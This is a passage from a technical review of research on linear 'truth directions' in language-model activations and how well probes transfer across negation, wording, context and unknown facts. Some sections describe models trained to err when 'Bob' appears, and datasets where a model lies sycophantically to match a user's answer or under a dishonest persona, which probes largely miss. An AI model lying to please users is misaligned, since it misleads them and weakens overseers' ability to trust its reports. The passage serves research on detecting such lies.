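In 2024, Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, an AI research group, used the variance formula from the previous section to argue that the top principal component of the pair differences also rewards consistency. If the scores *s⁺* and *s⁻* have the same variance *V* and a correlation of *r*, the formula simplifies to

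Var(*s⁺* − *s⁻*) = 2*V*(1 − *r*).

A feature that both texts share, such as the topic, has *r* = 1 and contributes nothing. Unrelated scores have *r* = 0 and contribute 2*V*. If one text always scores high when the other scores low, *r* is −1 and the contribution is 4*V*, the maximum. The method therefore favours directions along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, just as a consistent person would assert one and deny the other.

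This helps explain why the CCS loss added so little to Burns and colleagues' results. PCA can still fail, however, because *V* matters as much as *r*. A direction with *V* = 3 and unrelated scores contributes 6, more than the 4 from a perfectly consistent direction with *V* = 1. Something like this probably happened at the full stop in Schouten and Bloem's tests. The argument also assumes a reasonable balance of right answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that CCS can fail too without that balance.

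A direction can be perfectly consistent without tracking truth. Someone who gives "The Earth is flat" a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05 is as consistent as someone who does the reverse. A direction can also give a statement and its negation opposite scores for reasons unrelated to logic. In one dataset, Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones.

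EleutherAI found little evidence in its experiments that rewarding consistency helps. The team used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentioned Bob and to answer correctly when it mentioned Alice. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob, varying the weights on variance, consistency and other terms. Averaged over all layers, the best settings, which all rewarded variance and gave consistency no weight, had an AUROC of 0.648. The difference of means scored 0.63, and equal weights on variance and consistency, which amounts to PCA, scored 0.611. The team called the consistency term harmful in this comparison. They also said that all the effects were small, so the result may not hold elsewhere. It does agree with Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS depends mainly on its confidence term.

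### How a truth direction could arise in training

The arguments so far concern fitting methods and depend on the assumption that a truth signal exists. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed a reason why one would exist. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

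The paper's direct evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Among events with a definite label in a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.09% as "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both marked this way about 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would add to the count. The figures therefore show that events reported as not having happened tend to appear together, but not that false claims do.

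The theoretical part does not depend on those figures. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial four-token sequences, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are their attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose *ρ* is 0.8 and there are very many attributes. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 and spreading the remaining 0.2 over the others. A model that checks the first pair can do better, because a random attribute is almost never correct by luck. If the first pair is true, it can raise 0.8 to 1, which saves log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits of loss. If the first pair is false, it can spread the full probability over the attributes instead of 0.2, which saves log₂(1/0.2)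 = 2.32 bits. The average saving is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. In general it is

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*),

which is largest, at one bit, when *ρ* is one half. At *ρ* = 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, so training has much less to gain from a truth signal when nearly all the text is true.

### From cancellation to confidence

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages a learned contribution from each token so far. After training, "capital of France" adds to an entry for Paris as the next word and subtracts from an entry for France. "Paris" does the opposite, so their contributions cancel when the two appear together. When "Rome" follows "capital of France", nothing cancels, and the activation has four extra entries, for Paris, France, Rome and Italy.

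A linear probe cannot detect this difference directly. Each token adds its own contribution to the activation, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear score then has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it cannot place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

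Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, makes the difference between true and false pairs linear. Suppose all the learned contributions have size 1. At the attribute token, the activation has one entry of 1 for the token and another for its position. A true pair adds nothing, so the squared length is 2. A false pair adds four entries of size ½ after averaging, so the squared length is 3. Dividing by the length changes the position entry to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a false one, which a linear probe can separate.

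The same rescaling determines the model's confidence in the next attribute. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so dividing by its length gives the possible next words larger scores, and the correct attribute gets more of the probability. The prediction is less certain after a false pair because the scores are smaller and the correct second attribute gets the same score as the correct answer for the first subject.

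When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the model, with *ρ* at 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small models with more standard components, trained on English sentences paired by truth, went through the same two stages.

The evidence from large models is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, two false sentences before a prompt made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely than two true ones did. This fits the hypothesis, but a general tendency to continue a pattern would have the same effect. Across saved training stages of Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at the end, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. However, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation created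 the signal there, and the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present the mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one.

### Facts absent from the training text

In the toy model, a new subject has no learned contribution, so nothing can cancel the attribute's contribution. If the model has learned both candidate attributes from other subjects, as it might with two cities of birth, the attribute adds two entries of size ½ whether it is right or wrong. The squared length is then 2.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish true from false for a fact the model never learned.

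| First pair in the toy model | Squared length | Position entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Known subject, right attribute | 2 | 0.71 |
| Known subject, wrong attribute | 3 | 0.58 |
| New subject, right attribute | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| New subject, wrong attribute | 2.5 | 0.63 |

On unlearned facts, the direction should therefore do no better than chance at separating true from false, and scores should fall between those of known truths and known falsehoods. If the attribute is also new, it would add nothing and the pair would score as high as a known truth, so a probe of this kind could classify new pairs as true. Real models also have partial clues, such as a surname that suggests a nationality, so an AUROC somewhat above 0.5 on unlearned facts would not refute the account.

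"True" in this account means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training text, so a misconception that most texts repeat would count as true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives related evidence from the outputs of small models trained on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers. When all the errors followed one coherent false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 47% of pairs, about chance. The figure was 79% with two false rules and 86% with five. But when all the false variants were counted together, the correct answer's share of the probability was only 48% with two rules and 42% with five. The model preferred the correct answer mostly because the errors were split among several alternatives. A contrast pair includes only one false alternative, so it could make a preference for the most common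 answer look like a preference for truth.

Experiments must therefore determine which feature is most prominent in a trained model, and the answer may differ between datasets and prompts. They must also test whether the separation falls toward chance on facts the model cannot produce, and whether the direction follows the truth or the majority of texts when the two disagree. Farquhar and colleagues also call for evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the beliefs of the people it can simulate, which is a harder requirement to meet.

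## Tests on statements with known truth values

A fitted direction is informative only if it separates true from false among statements that were not used to fit it. A held-out test uses other statements from the same collection, so a direction fitted on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" is tested on sentences about other cities. A transfer test uses statements that differ from the fitting data in topic, negation, wording or task. Held-out scores on simple facts are now close to perfect, so most of the evidence about what a direction measures comes from transfer tests.

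### Early results, 2022 and 2023

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was on average four points more accurate than the models' own answers, but the gain varied widely. It was 12.7 points for T5, 5.7 for GPT-J, 2.2 for DeBERTa and 1.7 for UnifiedQA, while CCS did 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would have been 1.9 points. CCS was also less sensitive to phrasing. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

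Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets that a probe trained on labels could classify with at least 90% accuracy. One CCS probe fitted on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was not finding an unrelated shortcut in every dataset. But probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Part of that comes from scoring each probe with whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to its outputs gives the higher accuracy. The rest suggests that right and wrong answers differ along many directions. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four out of five errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

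Roger also fitted CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, yet removing a single direction, the difference of means, cut it to about 50%. Both results can hold if true and false activations differ by a vector *m* and vary little otherwise. Twenty mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with *m*. Each then picks up about 22% of the separation, which is enough for accurate classification if there is little noise. An accurate CCS probe can therefore point well away from the direction in which the two groups differ, and finding twenty such probes doesn't imply that there are twenty truth-like features.

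Marks and Tegmark tested whether directions carry over between topics, using LLaMA-13B and simple, uncontroversial statements. Probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers, such as "*x* is larger than *y*", were more than 92% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, whichever fitting method they used. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes were probably not relying on particular words. A more likely alternative is that they were tracking how plausible the text was. To check this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Those probes generally did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, especially where the likely wording was false, as it often is in negated sentences.

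These results come from models that are now several generations old. They showed that a direction found on one topic can transfer to others, and later studies have mostly tested how far it transfers.

### Why negation reverses the score

Negation was the first serious obstacle. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B's activations for affirmative statements, then tested them on negations of scientific facts and of claims about companies. Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding affirmative versions of the test statements and some negated statements on the other topic to the training data helped surprisingly little. They also ran CCS on statements paired with their negations. The linear probes had losses of only 0.002 to 0.004 but were right just 53% to 56% of the time, even when the probe's "true" side was chosen to give the higher accuracy. This is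 a practical example of Farquhar and colleagues' proof that a low CCS loss does not single out truth.

Marks and Tegmark saw the same problem in the geometry. The direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. They offered three hypotheses. The model might not represent truth at all, only features that correlate with it in particular datasets. It might represent the truth of each type of statement separately. Or it might represent both truth and other features whose correlation with truth varies between datasets.

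*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) makes the third hypothesis precise by proposing that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. Its axes are the general direction, *g*, and the polarity-dependent direction, *p*, along which the order of true and false statements is reversed for negated statements. The shift from false to true is proportional to *g* + *p* for affirmative statements and *g* − *p* for negated ones.

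This account explains why a probe can do far worse than guessing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is −0.415. If the two directions have the same length and *g* has length 1, *p* must have a length of about 1.56. The table shows how four statements score on *g* + *p*, the direction fitted only on affirmative statements.

| Statement | True | Position along *g* | Position along *p* | Score on *g* + *p* |
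|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | 1 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | −1 | −1.56 | −3.4 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | 1 | −1.56 | −1.4 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | −1 | 1.56 | 1.4 |

In 2026, Vicidomini found that a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The direction usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, so it carries a good deal of information about negated statements, but with the wrong sign. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

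That 0.954 is limited evidence for a general truth feature. The general direction was fitted partly on negated statements about other facts, so the test used a familiar kind of sentence. Any two vectors of equal length can also be written as the sum and difference of two perpendicular vectors, so the decomposition into *g* and *p* is always possible. Only success on new types of statement can show that the model represents *g*.

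The affirmative direction may well measure association, since its score in the table is positive exactly when Paris appears with France. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same reversal in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. A probe fitted on simple statements about cities scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. Other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly. The paper interprets this to mean that the simple-statement direction recorded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not".

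### Does the problem shrink in better models?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that negation is a problem for probes on weaker models. The researchers fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models, which suggests that the model matters more than the fitting method. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of the successes may reflect quite weak transfer.

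*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests that the results also depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on held-out statements from layer 4 onward. Its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero from layer 4 to layer 10, then became high in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the general and polarity-dependent directions each explained about 0.33 of the truth-related variance. When the shares are equal, *g* + *p* and *g* − *p* are at right angles, which is close to what Marks and Tegmark saw in layer 13 of an older model. On this evidence, the two-dimensional picture describes a stage where the model has not finished combining the fact with the "not".

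The two explanations are compatible, since a more capable model may finish processing negation by the layer researchers read, while a weaker one may not. Depth alone can't explain Vicidomini's result, because the reversal occurred at layer 14 of 28, close to layer 16, where truth was most readable in that small model. Negation no longer looks like a decisive objection to truth directions in capable models read at a middle layer, but it still shows that a probe can be almost perfect on held-out data while measuring something other than truth.

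### Harder tasks and explicit instructions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also varied how much work a statement takes to check. Some statements needed one or two facts, and some needed counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others needed arithmetic with one to three operations. Truth could be read from activations in early layers for statements about one or two facts, but only in much later layers for counting and arithmetic.

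At layer 25, a probe fitted on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones, but did much worse on arithmetic with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Transfer evidently depended less on a shared subject than on whether the model could evaluate the statement in few steps. Even a probe fitted on statements with two operations stayed below 0.65 on those with three.

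For arithmetic, the model may not have computed the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case no direction could detect it. The counting results are more informative. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, but one fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained information that distinguished true statements from false ones, and the direction for shorter lists missed it. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

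Adding a short instruction, with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, also changed the direction. For simple facts, probes fitted with and without the instruction were almost at right angles in some layers, and a probe fitted without it often lost accuracy when tested with it. Probes fitted under different instructions were closely aligned. Replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was readable, so the last token was not the cause. With an instruction, the model is about to give a verdict, which a probe may partly read. The experiment did not compare the probes with the model's answers, so it can't show whether this happened.

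### Context

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes fitted on plain statements still worked after five example questions and answers. It made almost no difference whether all five example answers were right or the last three were wrong. The probes' scores seemed to depend on whether the final answer was correct, with the earlier answers serving only as context. The probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of news articles, where "true" means faithful to the text instead of correct about the world.

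*How Context Shapes Truth* measured how context changes contrast-pair vectors. The researchers told four models to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant text such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, and compared the resulting vectors with and without the text. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers, then either stopped changing or grew. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than text that agreed with it.

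This result is weaker evidence about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. For a true statement, the vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false statement it is the reverse. The reversal applies both with and without the text, so it cancels when the two vectors are compared, and the measured angles would be the same if every truth label in the dataset were wrong. The angles measure how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, but they don't show whether that contrast is related to truth.

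### Altered wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of statements while trying to preserve their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, put clauses in an unusual order, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and flipped their labels. Unlike most researchers, they fitted a new probe on each altered version, so their test measures whether any probe of that type can still separate true from false, rather than whether the direction found on the original statements still works.

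On the original version of a simple true-false dataset, probes in Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Haller and colleagues found that probes separated true statements from false ones less well as the text became less like ordinary writing, which they measured by perplexity, a number that is high when a model predicts a text poorly. This happened in all four model families they tested. Larger models were no more robust, and separation declined fastest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. Separation fell about as quickly on exam questions that the model had answered correctly as on the full set.

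Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. That may be too strong, because a model that can't decipher a sentence full of typos might still have robust knowledge of the fact. The translation result is harder to explain this way, because translation lowered separation without measurably raising perplexity, though machine translation can introduce errors. Either way, a high score on tidy sentences is a poor predictor of performance on messy ones.

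Negation was the exception, hardly affecting the new neural-network probes. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated statements to the fitted probes rather than to the model's representation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* had attributed such failures to the model. The two-dimensional account allows both results, because true and false negated statements can separate well along *g* − *p* even when a probe fitted along *g* + *p* puts them in the wrong order.

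### Plausible falsehoods

Many test sets contain false statements that nobody would make. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a widely used dataset built mostly by replacing part of a true sentence at random, which produced falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that such sentences make the task too easy. A probe could do well by detecting absurd sentences.

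They first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's finding that neural-network probes in Llama 2-7b averaged 83% accuracy on topics left out of the fitting data. Azaria and Mitchell had also run a small test on 245 sentences written by another model, OPT-6.7b. Accuracy there was only 64% at the best layer, or 73% after adjusting the threshold. In OPT-6.7b, the probes were most accurate at layer 20 on the template sentences, but at the last layers on the sentences the model had written.

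Servedio and colleagues then built harder falsehoods. For each true sentence, they put every alternative value in the dataset into the same template and had the tested model compute the perplexity of each result. They sampled false versions with a preference for low perplexity, so that the model might plausibly produce them. As a rough check that the model knew each fact, they dropped those whose true version did not rank among the more plausible candidates. A second dataset used the model's own answers to quiz questions. They report that their results only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and that generalisation to model-generated statements "remains challenging".

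In the more optimistic *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions with 55.3% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the answers that a truth probe marked as correct, which were 80.3% of the total, accuracy rose to 64.1%. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right, so a rejection was quite informative. But they also imply that about 65% of the wrong answers passed the filter, even though the probe's direction is nearly perfect on sentences about cities and chemical elements.

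### The truthfulness spectrum

By 2025, researchers had evidence both that truth directions transfer widely and that they fail under fairly modest changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both findings are correct because a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several, and some that work in only one.

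One study tested truth probes mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on one type had AUROCs above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four.

Two further datasets involved lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its own. For the other dataset, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user expected falsehoods in this case, they counted true statements as lies.

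Probes fitted on the five types had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. The sycophancy result is a failure to detect what the model holds true, because the model had just given a different answer. It is less clearly a failure to track literal truth, since a model that first answered wrongly could switch to the right answer. The training that turns the base model into an assistant may contribute to the problem. Probes fitted on four of the five types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, compared with 0.62 in the finished version.

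The dishonest-person dataset's labels are the reverse of truth, so a direction that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near zero. A score near 0.5, which is chance level, suggests that the prompt disrupted the truth signal without turning it into a signal for honesty.

Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They take this as proof that general directions exist even where pairwise transfer fails. But to succeed on every domain, such a direction must score true statements higher on ordinary facts and false statements higher on the dishonest-person dataset, so "does what the user expects" would fit the labels better than "true".

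### One general direction or several local ones?

A probe that works on all domains has not necessarily found a feature the domains share. Suppose that true and false statements in one domain differ only in the first number of their activations, and in another domain only in the second. A probe along (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly in the first domain and is at chance in the second, and a probe along (0, 1) does the opposite. A probe along (1, 1) works perfectly in both. So two separate local features would produce both poor pairwise transfer and a successful joint probe. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, partly because adding the general and local directions to activations had different effects on the model.

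Ying and colleagues also looked for local directions. They removed a series of general directions from the activations and then fitted new probes on each domain. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. This shows that some of the separation between true and false statements is local, but it may not be about truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and its false statements in one domain might share a quirk of style that those in other domains lack. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data can contain such biases.

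The angle between two probes is not much help in deciding the question. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ*Σb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Σa* · *b*ᵀ*Σb*),

where *a* and *b* are the two probe directions and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the probes was fitted on that kind of statement and already sorts it almost perfectly, so anything strongly correlated with it must do well too. The 98% is therefore less surprising than it sounds. The formula does show how plain cosines can mislead. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if activations vary only in their first number, the two give identical rankings. Researchers who took right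 angles between probes as evidence of separate kinds of truth were relying on a weak measure.

Vicidomini fitted a single direction on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.638, compared with 0.841 for a full linear probe. On CounterFact alone, the figures were 0.792 and 0.854, so the gap was more than three times as large on the mixed data, though it also depends on how many of the facts the model knows. Vicidomini then fitted separate directions for different categories of fact and compared how they were arranged in 14 models. The arrangements agreed to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, which would be unlikely if the directions were accidents of fitting.

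The most useful test would fit a probe on many domains and try it on one that was left out. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes fitted on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks, whereas probes fitted on a single dataset had lost about 25% of their accuracy. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also report that diverse fitting data produces truth directions that are consistent across domains. These results favour a substantial component shared across domains. But Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly fitted detector.

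At a middle layer of a capable model, a single direction accounts for most of the separation between true and false short factual statements. In other cases, a family of overlapping directions fits the evidence better. The results on counting and sycophancy are hard to explain with a single direction, unless the model's representation of truth changes in those cases.

### What the labels leave open

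*Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted the same probes to statements about animals using Llama-3.1-8B with its trained weights and with random weights. AUROCs fell from 1.0 with the trained weights to between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones. For at least this dataset, the signal therefore depends on what the model learned in training, which rules out the possibility that the probe learns the facts from its labels and uses the model only as a record of the words. But training also teaches a model which words go together and what people usually say, so the control does not show whether the probes track truth or one of these.

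Higher accuracy on the same kind of statement doesn't show that a probe tracks truth rather than common opinion. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, and common opinion is wrong about 20 of them. A probe that perfectly tracks common opinion is 98% accurate. A probe that tracks truth but makes random errors on 3% of statements is 97% accurate, so a researcher who picks the probe with the higher score will pick the one that tracks opinion. On the 20 statements where common opinion is wrong, the opinion probe gets none right and the truth probe gets about 19 right.

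## Tests that compare facts a model knows with facts it does not

If a truth direction tracks what a model knows, its scores should separate true from false statements about facts the model knows, but not about facts it doesn't. For one contrast pair, the gap is the true statement's score minus the false statement's, or *v* · (*h*_true − *h*_false). The gap should be wide for "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and near zero for two statements about the birthplace of a chess player the model never learned about. Noise could still produce large gaps on some unknown facts, but these should be negative about as often as positive, so picking the higher-scoring statement would be right about half the time.

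### The know-rate comparison

Vicidomini came close to running this test by comparing two sets of facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first set has 45 pairs about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. The model completed such facts correctly in an informal check on a handful of prompts, and the direction's AUROC on this set was 0.938. The second set has 250 pairs from CounterFact. The model's know-rate on these was 32%, and the AUROC was 0.792. The AUROC was lower on the second set, as predicted, but the drop was smaller than expected from the know-rate.

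A rough calculation shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose the direction picks the true statement in 95% of pairs about known facts and in 50% of pairs about unknown ones. With 32% of facts known, it should be right in

0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.64

of all pairs. To reach 0.79, the model would have to know about 65% of the facts, twice the measured rate.

Part of the discrepancy arises because AUROC, unlike within-pair accuracy, also compares the true statement of one pair with the false statement of another, which can make it higher or lower. Suppose known truths always score highest, known falsehoods always score lowest, and statements about unknown facts fall in between. A comparison is then decided by chance only if both statements concern unknown facts, which happens 0.68² = 46% of the time. The AUROC would be 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77, while the within-pair accuracy would be 0.66.

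Real scores are noisier than that. If they are normally distributed with equal spread, known facts alone give an AUROC of 0.938, and unknown facts score halfway between known truths and known falsehoods, then the expected AUROC is about 0.67, still well below the observed 0.792.

One possible explanation is that the know-rate understates what the model knows. The know-rate test requires the model to produce the right answer, whereas the direction only has to rank two given endings. A model that had narrowed someone's citizenship to two or three countries would often fail the first test and pass the second. Sampling error is too small to matter much, since a rate of 32% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

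The other explanation is that the scores reflect associations between names and nationalities or languages. CounterFact includes people's mother tongues and citizenships, and a French-looking name could raise the score of "French" even if the model had learned nothing about the person. Cheang and colleagues left citizenship out of their dataset because a model can often guess it from surface patterns like this.

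Sorting the CounterFact pairs into known and unknown facts and reporting the gap for each group would help decide between these explanations, but Vicidomini does not do this. Later in the paper, Vicidomini applies a "knowledge gate" to categories of fact, such as official languages. However, a category passes if its own truth direction has an AUROC above 0.6, so using the gate means assuming the relationship that needs testing. The gate's results also don't match the know-rate well. OLMo-2-1B, with a know-rate of 33%, passes in at least 13 of 33 categories, while the smaller Granite model, with a know-rate of 26%, passes in at least 17.

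Comparisons between models also provide evidence. The table shows Vicidomini's CounterFact results for nine of the 14 models and how far the single direction falls short of a full linear probe in each.

| Model | Know-rate | AUROC of the direction | AUROC of a full probe | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
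| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2b, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite, 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite, 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

In the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, the direction works better in the model that knows more. This fits the prediction, but that model is also the larger one in each family, and larger models may also represent plausibility or association better. The two Gemma models are the same size, and the direction works better in the one that knows less. Across all 14 models, the correlation between know-rate and AUROC is only about 0.4. Vicidomini warns against comparing know-rates between families, because models differ in how they split text into tokens and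 how they tend to continue a sentence.

Vicidomini also proposes that truth is concentrated along one direction for known facts and more spread out for unknown ones, which would make the shortfall grow as knowledge falls. The evidence for this is weak. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shortfall was 0.051 on the familiar pairs and 0.062 on CounterFact. That difference is half the sampling error Vicidomini gives for a single AUROC on 250 pairs. Vicidomini also states that the shortfall decreases within each family as the know-rate rises, but in the paper's table it increases in Gemma, in Granite and between the two smaller Qwen models.

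### Errors that rest on an association

The know-rate comparison treats all unknown facts alike. Cheang and colleagues instead divided a model's wrong answers by how the model produced them. They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and took the most likely completion each time.

Cheang and colleagues build on a 2023 account by Geva and colleagues of how a model recalls a fact. Early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of the subject's name. In the middle layers, attention, the operation that copies information between tokens, moves some of it to the last token of the prompt. Upper layers then turn it into the next word. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,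 which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They call a wrong answer an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning that it depended on the subject more than a typical correct answer did, and an unassociated error otherwise.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The counts for Mistral-7B were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers probably fall below their own average. Some unassociated errors may therefore have depended on the subject as much as those correct answers did.

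Cheang and colleagues then tested five error detectors. They measured how well each one distinguished correct answers from associated errors and, in separate experiments, from unassociated errors. The table shows the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
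| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (last row) contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. Among the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. A detector could therefore score around 0.9 on unassociated errors mainly by detecting whether a person is famous. It would not help with associated errors, because those, like correct answers, are mostly about famous people.

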